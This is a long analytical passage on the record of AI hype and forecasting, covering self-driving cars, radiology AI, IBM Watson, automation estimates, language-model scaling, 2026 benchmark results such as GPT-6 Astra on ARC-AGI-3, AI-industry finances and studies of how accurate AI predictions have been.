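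The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of the study: the cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and they often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The empty cars can't explain why Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites other critics, who object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so a new car with automatic braking might explain part of the gap. That would matter more to someone choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend with a new car than to a city deciding whether to replace its current taxis and drivers.

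### The situations nobody thought of

Rare situations caused much of the delay in the spread of self-driving cars after 2015. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of awkward situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It would then meet one of them about every 1,000 miles, so a ten-mile demonstration would have a 99% chance of including none. In a million miles of testing, the car would meet only about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. Even if engineers fixed the problems with all of those, more than 90% of the kinds would remain for customers to encounter.

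Brooks met one such case outside his house in San Francisco. A delivery truck was parked on a steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. He walked toward the car until it backed away. It tried twice more before turning around, which he thinks it did only after a remote worker intervened. A human driver would have seen that the truck wasn't going to move and taken another street.

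Remote help covers many of these cases, but only if they don't all happen at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but sometimes asked a person to confirm. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests formed a backlog, cars blocked junctions and the company paused the service. A hypothetical fleet shows how such a backlog can form. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, about 33 people can keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask ten times an hour, the company suddenly needs more than 330.

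A single error can also stop a whole programme. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Uber halted its tests and later sold its self-driving business. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a self-driving Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information. Cruise had already carried thousands of passengers, but it never recovered from the suspension.

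Even a company with a good safety record can also struggle to get permission to operate. The Los Angeles Times reports that some officials in San Diego objected to Waymo's arrival and asked the state for more control over where the cars operate. In other large cities, officials worry about blocked traffic and the loss of driving jobs. Improving the cars would only add to the worry about jobs.

### Hinton and the radiologists

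In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had built AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Training a new doctor in radiology takes about five years in the United States, so one who started in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021, at the end of Hinton's five-year forecast.

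That person would have found work easily. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016. The consultant Brian Williamson, writing for the policy institute CEPA, notes that demand for radiologists is rising and hospitals report shortages.

By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. In a 2024 European Society of Radiology survey, 48% of respondents said they used AI, up from 20% in 2018. Most of the tools look for one thing, such as a bleed in the brain or a broken bone. Authorisation allows a company to sell a tool for a stated purpose, but it does not show that the tool can do a radiologist's job.

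Tools that did well in development also did worse at other hospitals. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons the networks did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. A likely reason is that a network could score well partly by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, which doesn't help a doctor tell apart patients at the same hospital. The networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, and pneumonia was about thirty times as common in one hospital's X-rays as in another's.

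Even a tool with no such flaw can create a lot of checking. Suppose 5 women in every 1,000 who attend breast screening have cancer, and a program detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women:

cancers flagged: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

healthy women flagged: 995 × 0.1 ≈ 100

For each cancer the program finds, it also flags about 22 healthy women, and somebody has to decide which of the flagged women need a biopsy. It misses one cancer in ten, so a hospital would be unwise to let it clear the women it doesn't flag by itself.

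Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's work. Dhanoa and colleagues timed radiologists in Vancouver and found that interpreting images took about 36% of the working day. The rest included talking to other doctors, supervising scans, performing procedures and teaching. A program that halved the reading time would free about 18% of the day. If scans and the work that goes with them grew by 5% a year, they would fill that time in about four years. Williamson adds that law and custom reserve some tasks for licensed people, and that patients want a person to hold responsible when something goes wrong.

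Regulation does not always slow adoption, and wide use of a tool can reflect who pays for it as much as how well it works. In 1998 the FDA approved the first program for marking suspicious spots on mammograms, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, soon paid extra for its use. Within about ten years, most American mammograms went through such software. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms and found that radiologists who used the software detected no more cancers than those who did not.

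Newer software has done better. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues used a deep learning program to decide whether each mammogram needed one reader or two. According to the 2023 results, this cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, and they found at least as many cancers. Hinton was right that networks would become very good at some of the reading.

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. His technical forecast was partly right by its ten-year deadline, but his advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. A country that had followed it would now be short of radiologists and would need at least five years to train more.

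### Watson in the cancer ward

After Watson won on *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, IBM said its first medical products should be ready in 18 to 24 months. It formally met that deadline by announcing products in early 2013, but had more trouble getting hospitals to rely on them.

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began a project in 2012 to have Watson read patients' records and suggest treatments, starting with leukaemia. By the time the university's auditors examined the project in 2016, it had cost $62 million, including about $39 million paid to IBM, and doctors were not using the program to treat patients. The hospital had also moved to a new electronic records system that the program did not work with. MYCIN's builders had avoided this kind of incompatibility in the 1970s by making doctors type everything in. The auditors reviewed contracts and spending, and said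 they were not judging the science.

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York helped IBM train a separate product, Watson for Oncology. They trained it largely on invented patients for whom they had chosen the treatments, so it learned the treatments preferred at one wealthy American hospital. In 2018 the health news site STAT published extracts from IBM's internal documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. One was to give a drug that can cause severe bleeding to an invented patient who was already bleeding. Nobody showed that the program had harmed a real patient.

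Hospitals tested Watson mainly by checking how often it agreed with their own doctors. It agreed with a panel in Bengaluru, India, in 93% of breast cancer cases, but with doctors at a South Korean hospital in only about half of colon cancer cases. Neither figure shows whether patients would have done better with Watson. A hospital would learn nothing from a system that always agreed with its doctors, and somebody would still have to find out who was right in any disagreement. The meningitis test of MYCIN avoided this problem by using outside judges who did not know which recommendations came from the program.

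The quiz was a poor guide to this work because its clues had known answers. A cancer patient's notes are full of abbreviations and gaps, and for many patients no published study settles which treatment is best, so a faster search would not find the answer.

IBM spent about $4 billion buying companies with medical data and software. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of the business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion. IBM had claimed that Watson would transform cancer care, and it did not. Another program may yet do so, but that would not show that Watson had been making progress toward that goal.

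### What the 47% measured

In a widely quoted 2013 study, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. According to Pethokoukis (2024) in *The AI Revolution*, they worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations, marking each one 1 if computers could do it and 0 if not. They then trained a program on these labels and used it to score about 700 occupations.

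The program saw each occupation as nine numbers from a government database, which measured things such as how much the job needed manual dexterity, originality, persuasion or care for other people. It returned a probability that the occupation was automatable. Frey and Osborne counted anything above 0.7 as high risk:

share at high risk = people in occupations scoring above 0.7 ÷ all employed people

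The threshold makes the result easy to misread. Raising the score of every occupation in a country from 0.69 to 0.71 would move the share at high risk from zero to 100%, but neither figure would show how many jobs were about to disappear. Frey and Osborne asked what might become technically possible over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs companies would actually automate.

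The program also didn't learn from any jobs that machines had already taken over. It could reproduce the researchers' opinions about 70 occupations quite accurately and extend them to the rest, but if the opinions were wrong, the scores would be wrong in the same way. It rated accountants and auditors at 94% and physicians and surgeons at 0.4%, the opposite of Hinton's verdict on doctors. It put writers and application software developers at about 4%, but language models later turned out to be better at their kind of work than at most manual jobs.

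Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn recalculated the risk for the OECD in 2016. They used a survey of individual workers' tasks, because people with the same job title can do quite different work. Many bookkeepers, for example, also deal with colleagues and customers. With the same threshold of 70%, the share of American jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9%. Both estimates started from the same opinions about what computers could do, so most of the difference came from assessing each job by its tasks instead of as a whole.

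Neither number has failed outright, because neither was a forecast of unemployment. American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 158 million in 2024, and Pethokoukis noted in April 2024 that the jobless rate was near its lowest in decades. These figures refute the reading of 47% as a prediction of mass unemployment, but not Frey and Osborne's own claim, since workers who lose one job to a machine usually find another, and total employment can rise as this happens. The second decade of their time frame also runs until 2033.

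A fairer test is whether the occupations they thought vulnerable began to shrink faster. In 2022 Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations that writers often named as at risk and found little sign of a faster decline. Scholl and Hanson also found that the pattern of automation did not change up to 2019. The technical estimate may still prove to have been early rather than wrong, but it was a poor guide to the labour market of the 2010s.

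Truck drivers were the standard example of workers AI was expected to replace. In 2018 the presidential candidate Andrew Yang told the New York Times that driverless vehicles alone would put a million of them out of work in a few years and cause riots. Instead, the number of Americans driving heavy trucks rose from about 1.8 million in 2018 to about 2 million in 2023. In the spring of 2025 a company called Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer asked for a person in the driver's seat, and Aurora put one there.

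## The language model boom, 2020 to December 2026

Missed deadlines for driverless cars helped persuade some observers that another AI winter was coming. In May 2018 the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski argued in a blog post, *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*, that networks had grown enormously since AlexNet without a matching growth in ability. In December 2019 Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, told Wired that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold a year and could not go from seven figures to nine or ten because "nobody can afford that". The next month the BBC asked in a headline whether the field was "on the cusp" of a winter.

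Pesenti was right about the costs but underestimated what companies would pay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, a nine-figure sum. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $202 billion on property and equipment, according to Globes' *החששות מבועה וההשוואה ל-2008*.

Piekniewski was also partly right, since ability does grow much more slowly than model size. But the improvement was regular enough for companies to plan around and useful enough to sell.

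### How prediction improved with scale

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Nobody has to label the training examples, because the right answer is simply the next word of an existing text. This was close to the kind of learning that Yann LeCun had called the cake in 2016, when he said nobody knew how to bake it. The measure of error is the loss:

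loss = average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next

A model that typically gives the right word a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.0. At 6.7%, the loss is about 2.7, or 10% lower.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added weights, text or computing power. For computing power, used as efficiently as possible, the curve was roughly:

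loss = constant × (computing power)^(−0.05)

Using ten times the computing power reduces the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power. The returns diminish steeply, but a company could now estimate a model's loss before spending the money to train it. It could not tell from the curve which abilities a lower loss would bring.

OpenAI built GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, almost 3,000 times as many as AlexNet. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues, showed that GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples typed before the question, with no change to its weights. Given some example sums, it got almost all two-digit additions right, about 80% of three-digit ones and about 10% of five-digit ones. A version with 13 billion weights got only about half of the two-digit additions right.

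Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to add. Memorization doesn't explain most of its correct answers, because OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. But GPT-3 usually failed at five-digit addition, which a person who knows how to carry digits can do, so it had learned something less than the rule. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis found similar gaps in its everyday knowledge. When they described a thirsty person who accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

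The first scaling results were partly wrong about how to divide computing power between model size and training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, outperformed an older model that had four times as many weights but was trained on about a fifth as much text. The two models took about the same computing power to train.

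### From continuing text to completing tasks

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a question might produce an answer or just more questions. OpenAI paid people to write good answers and rank the model's own, then used both to train it to give answers people preferred. Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it launched on 30 November 2022. One bank estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within about two months. Much of the jump in public expectations thus came from training that made existing abilities easier to use.

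From 2024 developers relied more on reinforcement learning, the method DeepMind had used for Atari games. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account in January 2025. Its model wrote several solutions to a problem, a program checked the final answers, and each solution earned 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training then made each solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

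advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The model becomes more likely to write solutions like the right ones, though nobody has shown it how to reason. DeepSeek's model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The method requires answers that a program can check, which is one reason to expect faster progress in mathematics and programming than in fields such as management.

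Developers also connected models to tools. A model writes a request, such as a search query or a piece of code. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. A system that repeats this loop to work through a long task is called an agent. Tools removed some weaknesses with little effort. For example, a model that is bad at five-digit addition can use a calculator.

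### GPT-6 Astra and the unfamiliar games

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The model's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must find out what each action does, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but the best language models scored below 1% when the ARC Prize foundation released the benchmark in March 2026.

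Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, at six settings for how much reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
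| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations. Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than it did without the adapter at the maximum reasoning setting.

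OpenAI and ARC Prize had disagreed about the test setup before Astra's release. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, blamed the setup for that score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

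Both positions are reasonable, because the two scores measure different things. A person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also play badly, and any developer can switch on the features that the adapter uses. Those features preserve the model's own work and don't supply hints about the games. The 99.9% is therefore the better measure of what the whole system can do, while the 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other models. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including one by the technology site TNW, which corrected itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On a like-for-like basis, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

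Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had earlier tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

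In its notes on one game, the model described the screen in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote one program to find routes through a maze full of guards, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols.

The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize had paid its human players $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or about $18 per completed game. For the same money, it could have paid people for more than 1,000 completed games. High costs limit how widely people use a system, but they are weak evidence about its abilities, and the cost of running a given model has usually fallen.

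This was a much better demonstration than most in earlier booms. Outsiders designed the games, kept the scored ones unpublished and reported all twelve results. DeepMind's Atari program needed a separate network and weeks of practice for each game, and similar programs failed when someone moved the paddle in Breakout. Astra used one set of weights for every game and worked out the rules as it played. Marcus claimed in 2018 that networks cannot go beyond their training examples. If that claim covered whole systems of this kind, the result is strong evidence against it.

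The result is limited evidence of general intelligence for two reasons. The format had been public since March, so developers could have trained models on similar games. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize pointed out, and most jobs don't. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

### Did everything improve together?

TNW reports that Astra did better than the model it replaced on some tasks and worse on others in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. A jump in general ability should have raised its scores on most kinds of task. Astra scored 61 on the firm's broad index, the same as the older model and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It gave far fewer false answers on a test of knowledge and did better on long office tasks, but it did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over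 long documents. The average could miss a real advance if some tests were already easy for the older model, but that would not explain the lower scores.

OpenAI also changed some figures in its launch announcement after publishing it. Fortune compared saved copies and found five altered results, including a rate of false answers that went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford called the practice of re-running tests until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that results often change in the last hours before a launch because developers are still adjusting the model, the harness and the grading. Some of the changes favoured a competitor, but a reader who saw only one version could not know how much the results depended on such adjustments.

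Mathematics gave a clearer result. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems with answers that a program can check, and its hardest level is Tier 4. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched that level in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98%. Epoch measured 97.6% and declared the level saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The 5% score and the later scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections might account for part of the rise, but not for most of it.

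FrontierMath uses problems whose answers are already known, whereas mathematicians spend much of their time on questions that nobody has answered. In November a mathematician at Anthropic said that he and Claude, the company's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's view that the proof "seems to be solid". If other mathematicians confirm it, neither a leaked answer nor a problem chosen to be easy could explain the result. It would still be hard to tell how much of the work was Claude's, since an expert worked with it throughout.

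A test can also be wrong in ways that only its heavy use reveals. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in published software, and a model passes if its repair satisfies a set of automatic tests. Companies quoted their scores on it for years. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's report, at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct repairs, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. The audit implies:

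problems with faulty tests: 138 × 0.594 ≈ 82

share of the whole benchmark: 82 ÷ 500 ≈ 16%

A model that repaired every fault correctly but knew nothing about the tests might therefore score only about 84%. A higher score could mean that the model had remembered the expected repair, so near the top of the scale the benchmark no longer distinguished programming skill from memorization.

Research has no answer key. In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al.) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had written for a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering. Those researchers then judged the agents' results and rejected both. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, researchers may favour their own way of answering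 a question, and both models are now out of date. But the study separates two skills that benchmarks usually combine, and it found the agents much better at carrying out an experiment than at judging whether it had shown anything worth publishing.

Newer models have not settled the matter. Within ten days in November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released three more Gemini 4 models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 took first place on Artificial Analysis's index with a score of 65, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. That score is not comparable with Astra's 61, because Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks between the two evaluations. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi thought Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less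 useful in many ways, and he kept using an older Claude model for most of his work.

### More code, few more programs

Deployment has grown fast by historical standards, but its measured results are much smaller than test scores would suggest. The share of American firms reporting AI use in response to the same US Census Bureau question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. Senator cites a much higher figure, 78% of organisations, from Stanford University's AI Index. Surveys of this kind tend to reach large companies, while most American firms are small. Neither percentage measures how much work the systems do, since a firm that uses AI to draft an occasional letter counts the same as one that has automated a department.

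*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may need more time to benefit from agents they have just introduced. Managers also find it hard to estimate what profit would have been without AI, so the 37% figure partly reflects their impressions.

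Software offers better evidence because programmers adopted language models early and leave public records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly, which suggests that few additional users wanted the new software.

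One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of making a program. Suppose it takes 36% of the work, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, which is what a rise of 180% means. If everything else takes as long as before, then:

overall speed = 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3

The 36% is invented to fit the result, but it shows how a large gain in one activity can raise total output by 30%. Even if writing the code took no time at all, output would rise by only 56%, because someone would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Reading scans is likewise only part of a radiologist's job. The limit rises if agents take over those other tasks too, and companies already sell agents that review and approve code.

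### Then and now

Senator first compares interest in language models with interest in expert systems in the 1980s. The first conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in 1980, had eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. At the conference's successor, the number of titles containing "large language model" or its abbreviation rose from one in 2022 to two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The conference is much larger than it was in 1980, so the speed of the recent increase is more informative than the total.

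Investment is also much larger than in the 1980s. Senator puts it at about $1 billion in 1985 and more than $252 billion in 2024. Prices roughly tripled between those years, so the real increase was about eightyfold. Both booms depended on specialised hardware, but makers of Lisp machines sold small numbers, mostly to research laboratories. Nvidia, which makes today's leading AI chips, is one of the world's most valuable companies. Cheaper general-purpose computers overtook Lisp machines, but they are less likely to overtake Nvidia's chips because Nvidia already has the scale that Lisp machine makers lacked.

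The two booms differ most clearly in revenue, for which Senator gives no figures. The expert systems market never came near its predicted $4 billion. Anthropic alone had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). By then, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in a year. Companies do pay for things that don't help them, as buyers of empty expert system shells found, but customers billed by usage can stop quickly, and Anthropic's existing customers were spending far more than a year before.

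Whether the investment will pay is a separate question. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the one before. The loss included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, which used no cash. The company also paid high prices for computing power on short contracts, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue. It has committed itself to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing:

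$895 billion ÷ ($17 billion × 4 quarters) ≈ 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate

Anthropic will need to keep growing quickly to afford this. Its revenue rose 47% in the quarter, which is still fast but well below the 144% of the quarter before. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue, so growth could slow if even one of them spent less.

The larger technology companies are under financial strain too. Four of them spent $202 billion on property and equipment in the quarter, about $26 billion more than the cash their businesses generated, according to Globes. A company can keep doing this for some time if lenders are willing, but it becomes more dependent on those lenders.

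### The market turns in November

Some lenders and shareholders became less willing to finance AI in the autumn. The Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, reached a record on 6 October but fell 5.5% on 5 November, after the Democrats won midterm elections in which opposition to data centres had been an issue. Lee's *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* also mentions higher interest rates and doubts about smaller firms that rent out AI chips. A 5.28% fall on 20 November wiped out the index's gains for the year, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Nvidia, which also had a leadership crisis, lost about 46% of its value in seven weeks.

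Anthropic went public during this period. Two days before its debut, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, but the final price was $83. The shares briefly fell below that the following week, then reached $110.76 on 1 December, as The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reported. By then, Nvidia's shares had recovered to about 34% below their October record.

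This was a serious fall in share prices, but not an AI winter. Nvidia still forecast revenue of $130 billion for its next quarter, and investors who sold were mostly worried about elections, borrowing costs and finance, none of which is evidence about what the models can do. Financial weakness could still spread, however. The European Central Bank warned of "circular links" between AI firms, which own parts of each other and have promised to buy each other's products. If a chip maker funds a customer that then buys its chips, the sale adds to revenue without showing that anyone outside the industry wants what the customer makes with them.

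Senator thinks and hopes that a gradual fall to realistic expectations is more likely than the other two endings he considers for a boom, disillusionment and explosion. He was writing soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, before the results of 2026. He also doesn't separately consider a boom in which the technology succeeds but its investors don't profit, which EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) calls a "profitability bust". American railway companies borrowed to build more lines than anyone yet needed, and many went bankrupt around the panic of 1873, but the railways remained useful. EconoFact wrote in December 2025 that income from AI software was still quite limited. It no longer is, but falling prices for models make it easier to imagine users rather than investors getting most of the benefit.

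### Will AI speed up its own development?

Optimists about AI capability can now argue that AI helps to build better AI, which few people could argue in the 1980s. XCON configured computers but did not help anyone write a better XCON. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". More than 20 researchers warned in a paper that month that the pace could become uncontrollable, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. In 1965, I. J. Good had expected something similar from the ultraintelligent machine he imagined.

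Whether this leads to an explosion depends on two rates. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation then makes research 25% faster. The following generations take 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on:

12 + 9.6 + 7.7 + ... = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

If the first generation takes 12 months and each generation makes research 25% faster, infinitely many generations would in theory fit into five years. But if each generation also takes 25% more work than the last, the two effects cancel out and every generation takes 12 months. AI could then do much of the research without progress getting any faster. The scaling results give some reason to expect the work to get harder, since each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in computing power.

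The share of code that a model writes is little evidence of either rate, because researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. Kirgis's agents were weak at interpreting results. Amodei knows more than outsiders do about how his company works. He was about to sell its shares when he made the claim, but he was also arguing that the industry should slow down.

*Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, looked for the effect in published measurements. Naam read OpenAI's results on tasks drawn from the company's own research as flat, which is hard to reconcile with AI already speeding up its own development. However, tests can miss the early stages of such acceleration, particularly if the gains go into unpublished experiments. Altman predicted on 1 December that progress would accelerate again in 2027 (ETV Bharat,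 *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026), but he gave no measure for checking this.

In September, Marcus still denied that Astra was AGI. His older proposal, to combine deep learning with tools such as programs that manipulate symbols, has held up better than his doubts about what networks could learn. When Astra wrote a route-finding program to get through a maze, it combined a neural network with the kind of search that AI researchers had used since the 1950s. But Marcus expected people to design the combination, and here the network wrote the symbolic part itself.

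## How accurate AI forecasts have been

Altman's forecast for 2027 and Marcus's criticism of deep learning are hard to score, but researchers have collected hundreds of forecasts that name a date or a number. Most of the older ones predict when human-level general intelligence will arrive, and these have either failed or can't be judged yet. Forecasts for the next year or two, such as those of benchmark scores, can be checked often enough to show whether people expect too much or too little.

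### The survey of 1972

The earliest known survey on the subject dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Donald Michie published the results, but as AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes, he wrote little about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

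The 27% of respondents who expected human-level intelligence within 20 years of the 1972 survey were wrong by 1992. Those who said 20 to 50 years were wrong by 2022, unless the launch of ChatGPT that November counts, and very few people think it does. About 59% of respondents therefore expected human-level intelligence too soon, while the rest have not yet been proven wrong. Those who said 20 to 50 years may not have been far off. If OpenAI is right that GPT-6 Astra marks the beginning of the "AGI era", a person who chose 50 years missed by only four. However, *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) suggests that the survey offered only about five options, so someone who expected to wait 35 years may have chosen 50.

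The median answer in the 1972 survey was 50 years, while almost all the surveys Grace knew of from later decades gave 30 to 40. This counts against the popular idea that experts have always said AI was twenty years away. Simon and Minsky made bolder predictions, but 63 people answered the 1972 question about dates, while the main collection of published predictions contains only eleven others from before 1980. By 1972, researchers had also had sixteen years since the Dartmouth workshop to become more cautious.

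### A misread column

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of AI forecasts, examined 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year by taking the midpoint of a range, the year the forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median of a group. If a forecaster had dated only a partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged.

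Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had reason to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. People tend to make good judgments on repeated, fairly predictable tasks with quick feedback. Someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years waits thirty years for feedback and hardly ever gets a second try.

Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those that had already failed.

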